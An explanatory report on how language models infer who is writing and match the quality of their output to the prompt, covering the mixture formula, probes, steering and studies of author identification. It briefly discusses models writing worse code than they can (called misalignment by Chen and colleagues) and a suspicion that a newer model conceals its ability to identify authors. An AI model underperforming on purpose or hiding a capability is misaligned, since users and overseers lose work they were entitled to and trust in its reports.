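# How language models infer who is writing and match the quality of their output to the prompt

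## What a language model learns from text by many writers

A language model is a computer program that estimates what is likely to come next in a text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing, including books, web pages, forum threads, scientific papers and computer code. The writers include experts and beginners, who contradict one another and make many different kinds of mistakes. It is therefore not obvious whose standard of work the model will follow when it writes.

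*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, got more tasks wrong when the earlier code in the prompt contained subtle mistakes. Suppose a programmer asks a model for a function that counts how few elements of a list must change before the list reads the same in both directions. The prompt also contains earlier functions from the same file, including one that takes the names of two planets and returns the planets whose orbits lie between them. In a careful version of the file, this function works whichever planet comes first. In a careless version, it returns the part of an ordered list that runs from the first planet to the second. This gives Saturn and Uranus for Jupiter and Neptune, but nothing for Earth and Mercury, because Mercury comes before Earth in the list. The careless code runs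 without an error message. The model may solve the list task below the careful code and get it wrong below the careless code, even though the task is the same in both files and has nothing to do with planets.

### Predicting the next token

A model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks. A large model's vocabulary typically holds between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens, according to *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026). The prompt is all the text the model is given before it writes. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "The food was", for example, it might give high probabilities to "delicious", "expensive" and "bland".

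To produce text, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the prompt, and repeats. Drawing a token this way is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most probable tokens. Each token the model writes becomes part of the prompt for the next one, just like the text the user typed. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) explains that during training the model instead predicts each token from the true text so far, regardless of what it would have written itself. The preceding text therefore contains only other writers' mistakes during training, but includes some of the model's own when it is in use.

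The training text needs no labels, because, as *Language Models* (2023) points out, every word in it already comes with the words that precede it. At each position the model incurs a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Over $N$ documents the total, called the loss, is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\log P_\theta\big(x^{(i)}_t \mid x^{(i)}_{<t}\big),$$

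where $x^{(i)}_t$ is the token at position $t$ of document $i$, $x^{(i)}_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the model. Training changes $\theta$ little by little so as to bring the loss down.

*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this logarithmic loss as a strictly proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities. For example, a weather forecaster who believes that rain is 30 percent likely should expect the best score from announcing 30 percent. *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) gives the corresponding result for language, that the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the frequencies with which words follow a given context.

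A language model learns how often people wrote each answer, whether or not the answer is correct. Suppose the training text includes a thousand worksheets by pupils who are weak at multiplication, and that after "7 × 8 =" seven hundred of them wrote 54 and three hundred wrote 56. On these worksheets, a model that gave 99 percent probability to 56 and 1 percent to 54 would have an average loss of about 3.23 (in natural logarithms). A model that gave 70 percent to 54 and 30 percent to 56 would have a loss of about 0.61. Training measures only the loss, so it favors the second model even though that model's most probable answer is wrong. On a page from an arithmetic textbook, the same model would do best to give nearly all the probability to 56. The model with the lowest loss is therefore one that can tell the two kinds of page apart and predicts a mistake wherever the writer would have made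 one.

Predicting text generally requires telling documents apart. *Generalization Bounds* models this by giving each document a hidden context. If the scene is friends in a bar, for example, "beer" and "wine" are more likely than the last few words alone would suggest. A writer's skill could be another such context, but the argument so far shows only that a perfect predictor would use it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models, which predict imperfectly, detect a writer's skill, and from what cues.

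Training only on good writing would not fully avoid the problem, because good writing also contains mistakes, some of them deliberate. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) observe in *Position* that a textbook may print a wrong answer to explain what is wrong with it, and they found such passages in a real training collection, including one on a common mistake in applying supply and demand. A model that has learned this pattern can continue a multiple-choice question with a wrong option followed by a paragraph on why it is wrong. This is a reasonable continuation, but an examiner who reads only the option letter will mark it as an error of reasoning, which it may not be. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) make the more general point in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* that models are trained to predict tokens accurately, which is different from doing tasks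 well.

### Base models and chat-trained models

This training is called pretraining, and a model that has had no other training is called a base model. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) notes that base models are not trained to take turns or follow instructions. Given a question, a base model may answer it. Chan and colleagues have also seen base models answer a question and then turn the question and answer into a new quiz item that asks whether the answer is true or false. A base model can still serve as a rough assistant if it is given a suitable document to continue. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe the usual method, which is to write the prompt as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, often after several sample conversations in which the assistant is helpful. The model is still predicting a document, and helpful replies are now the likely continuation.

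A chat-trained model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer as an assistant. Chan and colleagues describe two common stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on requests paired with good responses, with special markers around each part, and only the response tokens count towards the loss. In preference tuning, each request comes with a response that people (or another model) preferred and one that they rejected, and training makes the preferred response more probable relative to the other. Some developers also reward correct answers directly. Chan and colleagues emphasize the markers because, in the tuning data, the text after the marker that opens the assistant's turn is always a successful response, so the most plausible continuation now tends to be a good answer. They argue that when a chat-trained model gets a problem wrong, lack of ability is a more likely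 explanation than it would be for a base model.

Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary of the essay by Marks and colleagues, describes this further training as refining the Assistant, one of the many characters, or personas, that a base model can imitate. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona by what stays the same across one speaker's documents, such as traits, values and style. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has one persona, because the person and the situation together predict the writing. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) holds that a dialogue system is always playing some character and has no true self that a clever prompt could expose. Marks and colleagues, however, leave open how much of an assistant's behavior its persona explains.

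Most people now use only chat-trained models, through chat applications and coding tools, so their experience is little help in judging what a base model does with a badly written prompt. The two types have also become harder to separate. Developers often mix questions with correct answers into the pretraining text, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes a recipe that includes instruction following in that text from the start, so that no separate second stage is needed. Web text also now contains a good deal of machine writing. For this reason, *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) treats OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively clean base model and warns that newer ones such as Llama may have trained on the output of other models. Chan and colleagues reply that the distinction still holds, because developers deliberately leave faulty reasoning out of tuning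 data but not out of pretraining text. That seems right, but a recent base model may have picked up some of the assistant's manner before any chat training, so experiments on old and new base models are not strictly comparable.

### Capability, behavior and intent

The model gave a wrong list function to the programmer whose file contained the careless planet function, but it may still be able to write a correct one. What a model can do can differ from what it does under a particular prompt, and both can differ from what the user wants.

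Capability is the hardest of these to establish, because a failure never quite proves that a model lacks it. Chen and colleagues count a model as capable of a task if some technique can make it perform the task using what it has already learned. The technique may be a better prompt, further training on far less data than pretraining used, or a direct change to the model's internals. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines the term more narrowly. It counts a capability as latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs training to acquire it. It also requires the behavior to hold up under small changes of wording, so one lucky success does not count. In this report, a latent capability is something a model can be shown to do under some prompt or after light training, though it does not do it under the prompt at hand. "Light" is vague, but the amount of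 training matters because enough of it will teach a model nearly anything, and the test would then measure what the model had just been taught.

Behavior is what the model actually writes. Marks and colleagues give the example of base models trained on huge amounts of good and bad code. These models can write good code but often do not, because good code is not always the most probable continuation. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) makes a related distinction between a system's capabilities and its propensities, or tendencies to act in certain ways, and criticizes tests that do not separate the two.

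Intent here means what the user wants. The programmer presumably wants a list function that works, whatever the quality of the code above it, but a teacher preparing a debugging exercise may want the broken one. Chen and colleagues define misalignment in terms of this intent. They call a model misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, even though it can produce the preferred one and can distinguish the situations in which users want each. A model that lacks the ability is incompetent rather than misaligned. They are wary of attributing intentions to the model itself, and suggest only that Codex is better described as "trying" to continue the prompt than as "trying" to help.

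Quality matching means that the correctness or skill of a model's output rises and falls with the quality of the prompt while the task stays the same. The task must stay the same because a model that does worse on harder problems is not necessarily responding to the quality of the prompt. This definition does not specify the cause. Poor code in the prompt might lead the model to predict what a poor programmer would write, or it might give the model a faulty pattern to copy. It might also be so unlike the training text that the model's predictions get worse in general.

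### Demonstrations, probes and steering

One basic method researchers use to separate such causes is to change the demonstrations in a prompt. A demonstration is a worked example placed before the question. "France: Paris. Japan: Tokyo. Peru:" contains two, which show a model what to do without any instruction. An experimenter can change Paris to Lyon and see whether the model's answer for Peru gets worse. It is uncertain what a model learns from demonstrations, and Chan and colleagues caution that it may be little more than the format.

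A probe is a simple classifier that reads some property from a model's activations, the numbers it computes between prompt and prediction. Andreas (*Language Models as Agent Models*, 2022) trained a small model on an artificial encyclopedia whose authors held conflicting beliefs, then used a probe to look for the type of author in the activations partway through an article. The training text had no labels identifying the authors. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, though the model may not use it.

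Steering tests whether a model uses the information represented in its activations. The experimenter adds a direction, in effect a fixed list of numbers, to the activations while the model writes, and observes how the text changes. *The Assistant Axis* took a direction associated with the assistant character in chat-trained models and added it to base models completing openings such as "My job is to", to see what kind of speaker they would write as.

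### Whose work the model continues

The central question is whether a model imitates the writer it infers, continues the patterns in the prompt, or writes as one fixed assistant. Author inference means the model forms an internal estimate of the writer's traits from the prompt and uses it to predict the text that follows. Surface continuation means the model repeats or extends patterns in the prompt without forming such an estimate. A fixed assistant would write to its own standard whatever the prompt looked like.

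These possibilities lead to different expectations for the programmer's file. If the model infers an author, the planet function is evidence of a careless programmer, who might make a quite different type of error in the list function. A credible note that a more skilled colleague wrote the rest of the file should then improve the list function, even though the planet code is still there. If the model extends surface patterns, it should repeat the same kind of faulty slice wherever the list task allows one, and the note should matter little. A competent fixed assistant would write the list function correctly below either version of the planet function, and might mention the Mercury bug. A single model could do all of these to some degree, in proportions that depend on its size, its training and the prompt.

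## The writer as a hidden variable in next-word prediction

The programmer who wrote the careless planet function didn't state their skill level, so anyone predicting the quality of the next function has to judge from the code. Statisticians call a quantity like the programmer's skill a hidden variable because it influences the data without appearing in them. Probability theory has an exact rule for making predictions when a variable is hidden, and author inference is the proposal that language models learn to approximately follow this rule.

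### The mixture formula

Suppose that every document has one author and that authors come in a limited number of types. Let $a$ stand for a type, such as "careful" or "careless". Then

$$p(\text{next}\mid\text{prompt})=\sum_{a}p(\text{next}\mid a,\text{prompt})\;p(a\mid\text{prompt}).$$

The vertical bar means "given". The left side is the probability of a particular next token given the prompt. On the right, $p(\text{next}\mid a,\text{prompt})$ is the probability that an author of type $a$ who had written this prompt would continue with that token, and $p(a\mid\text{prompt})$ is the probability that the author is of type $a$, given the prompt. Their product is the probability that the author is of type $a$ and writes that token. Since each author has exactly one type, adding these products over all types (the $\sum_a$) gives the total probability of the token on the left side.

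Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$p(a\mid\text{prompt})=\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid a)\;p(a)}{\sum_{b}p(\text{prompt}\mid b)\;p(b)}.$$

Here $p(a)$, the prior, is the share of documents by authors of type $a$, and $p(\text{prompt}\mid a)$, the likelihood, is the probability that such an author would write exactly this prompt. The denominator adds up the same product for every type $b$, which makes the weights sum to one. The resulting weights are the posterior.

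The formula is an identity that holds for any collection of documents sorted into types, whether by author, topic or language. A model with the lowest possible loss must output the left side, but it need not calculate the right side to do so.

### A worked example

Suppose careful programmers wrote 70 percent of the files in the training text and put a bug in 5 percent of their functions, while careless programmers wrote the other 30 percent and put a bug in 30 percent of theirs. Suppose also that, for a programmer of known type, a bug in one function makes a bug in the next neither more nor less likely. Before seeing any code, the predicted bug rate is

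$$0.70\times0.05+0.30\times0.30=0.035+0.090=0.125.$$

Now the prompt contains one buggy function. The two products that Bayes' rule needs are the ones just computed, 0.035 for careful and 0.090 for careless. The probability that the programmer is careless is therefore 0.090 / 0.125 = 0.72, and the predicted bug rate for the next function is

$$0.28\times0.05+0.72\times0.30=0.014+0.216=0.23.$$

After two buggy functions, the products are 0.70 × 0.05² = 0.00175 and 0.30 × 0.30² = 0.027. The probability of "careless" rises to 0.027 / 0.02875, or about 0.94, and the predicted bug rate rises to about 28.5 percent. If the prompt instead contains one clean function, the products are 0.70 × 0.95 = 0.665 and 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21. The probability of "careless" falls to 0.21 / 0.875 = 0.24, and the predicted bug rate falls to 11 percent.

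| Functions in the prompt | Probability of "careless" | Predicted bug rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 12.5% |
| one clean | 24% | 11% |
| one buggy | 72% | 23% |
| two buggy | 94% | 28.5% |

If $w$ is the probability that the programmer is careless, the predicted chance of a bug is $0.05(1-w)+0.30w=0.05+0.25w$. Since $w$ cannot exceed 1, this prediction cannot exceed the careless programmer's rate of 30 percent, however many bugs the prompt contains. A third buggy function raises it only to 29.7 percent. Surface continuation has no such limit, which matters for experiments meant to distinguish the two accounts.

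One bug is much stronger evidence than one clean function. A bug multiplies the odds that the programmer is careless rather than careful by 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, whereas a clean function multiplies them by 0.70 / 0.95, or about 0.74, because careless programmers also write clean functions most of the time. It therefore takes about six clean functions to cancel one bug. A believable note about the author changes the prior instead. If the note raised the share of careful programmers from 70 to 95 percent, the predicted bug rate after one bug would be 11 percent rather than 23.

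### Authors with beliefs, desires and intentions

Andreas first stated this idea in full for language models, though Marks and colleagues also credit janus, a pseudonymous writer who published in the same year. Andreas's first claim (C1) is that a model predicting the next word sometimes infers the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, at least approximately and in part. The second (C2) is that this inferred state then causes what the model writes, much as a person's intentions cause what they write.

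The terms come from the philosopher Michael Bratman's belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about how the world is and desires about how it should be, and forms intentions based on both. Andreas describes how training text is produced in the same way. An author drawn from a population has certain beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and writes a text as a result. The model is trained only on the text. The type $a$ in the mixture formula is then a set of beliefs and desires. The scheme doesn't represent skill separately, but it can treat some kinds of carelessness as false beliefs. The programmer with the faulty planet function presumably wanted it to work and wrongly believed that the first planet named would always be the one nearer the sun.

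A model keeps inferring who the author is as it writes, using its own output as evidence. Andreas imagines a model that has written "The best evidence that rutabagas are" and then happens to sample the word "sentient". To continue plausibly, it must now predict what else a person with this rare belief would think. Similarly, in the bug example, if the model happens to put a bug in the first function it writes, the predicted bug rate for the second rises from 12.5 to 23 percent.

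Andreas tested both claims on the artificial encyclopedia. Each of its 10,000 articles consisted of ten simple statements, such as "cats are mammals". One third of the authors believed the statements on list A, another third believed those on list B, and the rest believed everything on both lists, including the contradictions. The model was a small recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a summary of the text so far, called its hidden state, after each one.

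Of the articles the network generated, 31 percent were consistent with an A author, 33 percent with a B author, and 36 percent only with an author who believed both lists. These shares are close to the prior of one third each, which the mixture formula predicts for an empty prompt. A probe on the hidden state at the fifth token identified the author type of new articles with 98 percent accuracy. That may be close to the best possible accuracy, because an author who believes both lists will sometimes pick all five statements from the same one. If each statement is one token and the lists are equally long with no overlap, this happens one time in sixteen. Even a perfect classifier would misidentify the author in those cases, so its overall accuracy would be about 97.9 percent. For C2, Andreas set the network's initial hidden state to the average state from A articles, and it wrote A statements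 89 percent of the time.

The experiment shows that next-word training can produce an author variable that nobody labeled and that controls the output. But Andreas built the encyclopedia so that the type of author was almost the only thing to learn. Real text has far more writers than a model could represent one by one. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, a 2023 paper that follows up this work, proposes that models group writers with shared features into personas and use these to predict how a writer will behave in contexts where that writer never appeared in training.

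### The sentiment neuron

An earlier experiment found something similar in real text. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on more than 82 million Amazon product reviews. The network predicted the text one byte (roughly one character) at a time and never saw the star ratings. When they trained simple classifiers on its hidden state, they found that a single unit carried most of the information about whether a review was positive or negative.

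A threshold on this one unit classified the sentiment of IMDB film reviews with 92.30 percent accuracy, compared with 92.88 percent for all 4,096 units together. (Andreas describes the figure as accuracy at predicting star ratings, but it comes from the film reviews.) Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at a positive or negative value while the network wrote reviews, and the reviews generally had the matching sentiment. The negative reviews sometimes contained positive sentences, perhaps because the training data had more than five times as many five-star as one-star reviews.

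Radford and colleagues suggest that the network learned sentiment because it is so useful for predicting the text of a review. This fits the mixture formula, with the reviewer's attitude as the hidden variable. But the unit may not represent a reviewer. Its value shifted within a review as the tone changed, and the network seemed to rely mostly on the last few sentences of long documents. A running measure of tone would behave similarly. Attitude also differs from skill, since an expert and a beginner can dislike the same product.

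### Inferring a concept from demonstrations

The same mathematics can explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from demonstrations. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) argue that models can learn to do this from ordinary documents, even though few of them consist of unrelated examples in a row. The sentences of a document share a hidden concept, which the model must infer to continue coherently, and it can infer the concept shared by a prompt's demonstrations in the same way. Biographies, for example, tend to move from name to nationality to occupation. A model that has learned this can infer from "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" that a nationality should follow "Marie Curie was".

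In the paper's formal setting, a concept $\theta$ takes the place of the author type $a$. Each document begins with a random draw of $\theta$, which defines a hidden Markov model, a process that moves randomly between unseen states and emits a token at each step. A prompt contains $n$ independent examples of $k$ tokens each, all produced under one concept $\theta^*$ and separated by a delimiter such as a line break. The model may not be able to infer $\theta^*$ from such a prompt, because it is unlike the training documents. A biography, for example, would rarely jump from Einstein's nationality to Gandhi's name.

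The weight of a rival concept $\theta$ relative to $\theta^*$ is proportional to $e^{n\,r_n(\theta)}$, where

$$r_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^*)}.$$

If $r_n(\theta)$ settles at a negative value as examples accumulate, the rival's weight shrinks exponentially. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens when

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^*\,\|\,\theta)>\epsilon_{\text{start}}+\epsilon_{\text{delim}}.$$

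The term $\mathrm{KL}_j$, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average evidence that the $j$-th token of an example gives for $\theta^*$ over $\theta$. The terms on the right bound the misleading evidence from the unnatural joins between examples. If the condition holds for every rival, the model's most probable answer approaches the best possible one as $n$ grows. If it fails for some rival, longer examples still reduce the error, because concepts that are hard to tell apart also lead to similar predictions. The careless programmer's file is simpler because it has no unnatural joins. Each function in the file gives about 0.32 natural-log units of evidence for "careless" on average, so the odds of "careful" typically shrink by about 28 percent per function.

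The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution perfectly and that $\theta^*$ was among the training concepts, all of which have nonzero prior probability. It also assumes that the delimiter does not strongly favor any concept, that examples start much as text normally does after a delimiter, and that no token or change of state is impossible under $\theta^*$.

Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on 1,000 artificial documents generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with more and longer examples, as the theory predicts, but the networks could not learn from examples if the training data had only one concept or if the prompt used a concept absent from training. Reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40 percent, although their order was irrelevant to the task. The experiments support the idea that networks infer a property shared across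 the text, but they did not vary the quality of the examples, so they do not show that networks infer skill.

### Where the formula is an idealization

Real language models do not apply Bayes' rule exactly. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested several models on data whose order carries no information, such as tosses of a biased coin. After seeing fifty tosses, a Bayesian predictor must give the same average forecast for the next toss as for one much later, because the tosses it generates in between add no information. Most models stayed close to this requirement over 25 further tosses but violated it more often over 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly violated it even over a shorter run.

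Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, agree that models are not exactly Bayesian but find that the deviation can have little effect on prediction. After 256 binary symbols, and with light smoothing of their probabilities, two Qwen2.5 models were only 0.020 and 0.011 bits worse than an exact Bayesian predictor at predicting the next symbol. The two results are compatible, since a model can predict the next symbol well and still drift when it continues from its own output for a long time.

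The formula also fits some behavior that involves personas. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) gave chat-trained models up to 128 yes-or-no answers typical of a persona, such as a narcissist, and measured how readily the models continued in character. A Bayesian model with four fitted parameters predicted average behavior in held-out conditions with a correlation of 0.98. However, the log odds of the persona grew with $N^{1-\alpha}$ rather than with the number of examples $N$, so each new example counted for less than it would under Bayes' rule. Reward training may also have changed the mixture in these models.

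A good fit does not show that the hidden variable is an author. Falck and colleagues cite a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti, which implies that any predictor unaffected by the order of its observations is equivalent to a mixture over some hidden variable. In the bug example, that variable could be the file's bug rate rather than its programmer.

Evidence from inside models is more direct, though it comes mainly from small ones. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on rolls of dice with different hidden biases (*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*). The models' activations combined a direction for each die, weighted approximately by that die's Bayesian posterior probability. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) also reports that small transformers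 closely tracked exact posteriors, though their errors grew on sequences longer than those in training.

Transformers trained on enough different dice could also predict rolls of new ones, using a nearly separate set of directions that encoded statistics of the rolls so far. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) describes such behavior as a weighted average of two predictors, one that has memorized the training tasks and one that generalizes beyond them. A model that generalizes could predict a bug rate above the 30 percent ceiling for a file worse than any in its training data, so exceeding the ceiling would not by itself rule out a Bayesian explanation. Yan and colleagues also found that their account did not hold for an artificial bracket language, where no short summary of the earlier text is enough to predict what comes next. Computer code may be closer to that case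 than to dice, because a line can depend on a definition hundreds of lines earlier.

The assumption of one unchanging author per document is also false. A programmer who writes carefully in the morning may write carelessly at night. A hidden variable that changes over time can represent this, and *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that the activations of a trained transformer encoded probabilities over hidden states that changed within a sequence. Documents with several authors are harder, because the model must also infer who wrote which part. In a shared code file, one contributor's bug is weak evidence about another's skill. Andreas adds that some text comes from automated processes and has no author with intentions.

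Models can also fail to write consistently as one author. In an example from Andreas, a version of GPT-3 was given a sentence whose writer had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, and it added that she had always made it for them when they were a child. Andreas notes that models learning hidden variables from unlabeled data often infer the wrong values, and suggests that annotating even a few documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might help.

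## What models can tell about a writer, and how this is measured

Andreas could check the network's guesses about the encyclopedia's authors because those authors were artificial. With real writers and large models, the simplest test is to show the model a text and ask who wrote it. The model can answer correctly either by estimating a stranger's traits from the way they write or by recognizing an author whose other work was in its training data. For the careless programmer's file, it would have to estimate traits, since it can hardly recognize a programmer who has published nothing.

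### Asking about a stranger

*Language Models Model Us*, a research project from 2024, gave GPT-3.5 essays that users of the dating site OKCupid wrote in 2012. The model read about 300 words per person, and most experiments covered 300 people. Each prompt quoted the text and asked one question, such as whether the author was male or female, and the model had to pick one of the listed answers. The baseline used only how common each answer was.

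| Trait | Baseline accuracy | GPT-3.5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 50.4% | 86% |
| Ethnicity | 60.2% | 82% |
| College education | 55.6% | 79% |
| Age (up to 30, or over 30) | 53.2% | 66% |
| Sexual orientation | 93% | 67% |

The model did much better than the baseline on the first three traits but far worse on sexual orientation. Always answering "straight" would have been right 93 percent of the time, so the model evidently labeled many straight writers as gay or bisexual.

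Accuracy on gender fell only from 90 to 88 percent when the researchers removed profiles containing words that indicate the author's gender, so those words explain little of the result. The old essays might have been in the training data, so the researchers also tested student essays too recent to have been included. Accuracy on gender was still 80 percent, even though the students were writing on set topics and not about themselves.

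An earlier experiment by Staab and colleagues tested how well models could infer eight traits from 520 real Reddit profiles. According to *SPARC* (2026), it showed that models can infer personal information without having memorized the text. But the labels came from human annotators, so the scores measure agreement with those annotators, who may make the same mistakes about a stranger as a model does.

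Models can also mistake a style for a trait. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by students aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked the models to match each answer to its writer's age and gender. The 17-year-old wrote formal, hedged sentences, while the 45-year-old joked about hockey tickets, so style was a misleading clue to age. Claude Fable 5 labeled the 17-year-old's answer correctly in 33 of 36 trials, but DeepSeek V4 assigned it to an adult in 38 of 42. When Lee withheld the labels and asked for an age, the best model gave an acceptable estimate for the 17-year-old in only a third of trials, and three models never did.

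Three texts on one topic cannot show how common such errors are. The errors also don't necessarily hurt prediction, because a teenager and an adult who both write formally may continue an essay in much the same way. A model can therefore predict the next sentence well and still be wrong about the writer's age.

### Recognizing a known writer

Language models are far better at recognizing some writers than most people would expect, but they can't recognize everyone. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access, writing samples or a list of candidates. Claude Fable 5.2 named the reviewer of 55 percent of 15,000 anonymous reviews for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference, although neither the reviews nor the reviewers' identities had been public. It also found the username behind 69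 percent of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in the past year. People seem to be much worse at this. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), researchers tried to pick the author of an anonymous paper from a few candidates and were right 11 percent of the time, compared with 42 percent for language models.

Many of the writers in these tests were already familiar to Fable 5.2, although the texts were new to it. Desai and colleagues asked another model, Claude Opus 5.5, how familiar it was with each author. It named the writer of 92 percent of stories by authors it rated as well known, 20 percent of those by moderately familiar authors, and none of 91 stories by unknown ones. In the mixture formula, a prolific author can be a separate type, with a likelihood so distinctive that one page may be enough to identify them. An unknown author has no type of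 their own, so the model can at best place them in a group.

In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper reports that Claude Opus 4.7 identified Piper from 125 words of an unpublished draft. It could not identify a friend of Piper's who has published little, but it wrongly guessed two other members of the friend's chat group, one of them Piper. Piper suggests that people pick up habits of style from their circle. If so, the model correctly inferred the group and then named its best-known members. A reader of the article proposed instead that Piper is a good guess whenever someone asks a model to name an author, because Piper is known for asking that question. Piper also found that the reasons the models gave were often nonsense, which makes them poor evidence of the cues the models used.

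A model's answers also depend on its chat training. *Claude doesn't know who you are* reports that Opus 4.7 had often identified the blogger, while Opus 4.8 refused more often and never guessed correctly. Some commenters suspect that the developer trained the newer model to conceal the ability, and others that it is worse at several things. These are anecdotes, but they show why a model's failure to name an author is weak evidence that it can't identify them.

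The pseudonymous essayist Gwern makes the same point in *Quantifying Truesight With SAEs*, where "truesight" means a model's ability to infer things about an author. Asking a model direct questions gives only a lower bound on this ability, because the model may not state everything it has inferred and nobody can think of every question. Gwern proposes using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many simpler features, to find the features that stay constant across one author's texts. Researchers could then force those features on while the model reads a different author and measure how much worse its predictions become. This would show how much author inference contributes to prediction, perhaps in hundredths of a bit per character, but Gwern reports no measurements.

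### Reading a user's traits from activations

In 2024 Yida Chen's group at Harvard looked for such inferences inside the chat model Llama-2-Chat-13B. The group wanted to build a dashboard where people could see and change what the model had inferred about them.

To train probes, the group needed conversations with users whose traits were known. Such real data are scarce, so the group had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, which produced between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait. As a check, GPT-4 read the conversations and guessed the traits. Its guesses matched the assigned trait 88 percent of the time for age, 93 percent for gender and 95 percent for socioeconomic status.

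The group next recorded the model's activations on each conversation and trained linear probes on them. A linear probe scores each category by multiplying every activation by a learned weight and adding up the results, then predicts the category with the highest score. For the "reading" probes, the group added a prompt asking the model about the user and used the activations after that prompt. The "control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message. The reading probes were right 94 to 98 percent of the time and the control probes 91 to 96 percent.

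The weights for a category also define a direction in the activations that can be used to steer the model. For example, the group could make the model treat someone as college-educated by adding the control probe's direction for that category while the model wrote its answer. The steered answers shifted to suit the new kind of user.

The group also tried the dashboard with 19 people. *Language Models Model Us* reports that the probes' average accuracy rose from about 55 percent at first to 80 percent later in the chat. But the participants could see the model's estimates as they typed, so they may have changed how they wrote.

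### What the wording alone reveals

Accuracies above 90 percent may not be strong evidence that the model represents its user. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, found that the wording of the conversations predicts the same traits about as well. Garg trained a simple classifier, without a language model, on weighted counts of words, pairs of neighboring words, and strings of two to four characters.

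| Trait | Wording only | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording only, across sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% | 88% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% | 76% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% | no data |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

Every reading probe scores within the margin of error of the wording classifier, and every control probe scores below it. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on conversations written by Llama-2-Chat. The drop in accuracy indicates that the classifier had partly learned GPT-3.5's own style of imitating a type of user, such as an older one.

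Garg calls the score from wording alone the floor, and the gap between the floor and the best possible score the headroom. A probe must score above the floor to show that the model has inferred something that simple word counts miss. Here the headroom was only 2 to 8 percentage points, because the role-players had written their messages to reveal the trait, which a real user asking how to fix a leaking tap has no reason to do.

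The critique doesn't show that Llama-2-Chat lacks a model of its user. A system that did infer education would also score about 97 percent on these conversations, so the published accuracies can't establish whether Llama-2-Chat does. A better test would train the probe on one kind of text and apply it to another in which the same words no longer help. Garg gives an example from research on whether models represent truth. A wording classifier trained on number comparisons fell to 49 percent, about chance, on statements about Spanish–English translation, while probes trained on the activations reached 97 percent.

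### Traits inferred from names, jobs and tastes

In *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) used a similar design for users' traits. They wrote 2,500 messages in which a user states their gender, race and class outright and mentions someone who differs from them, such as a poor user mentioning a rich neighbor. They trained probes on the activations of four open models at the last token of each message. Including the other person was meant to teach the probes to distinguish the user's traits from other people's. They then applied the probes to messages in which the user gave only a name, an occupation or a preference.

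The probes generalized well. In the French model Magistral, the gender probe separated typically male from typically female first names with a score of 0.989, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the Chinese model Qwen3, the gender probe's output for occupations rose with the share of women in each job in the United States, with a rank correlation of 0.866. The class probe's output correlated less strongly with hourly wages, with correlations between 0.396 and 0.701 in the three larger models.

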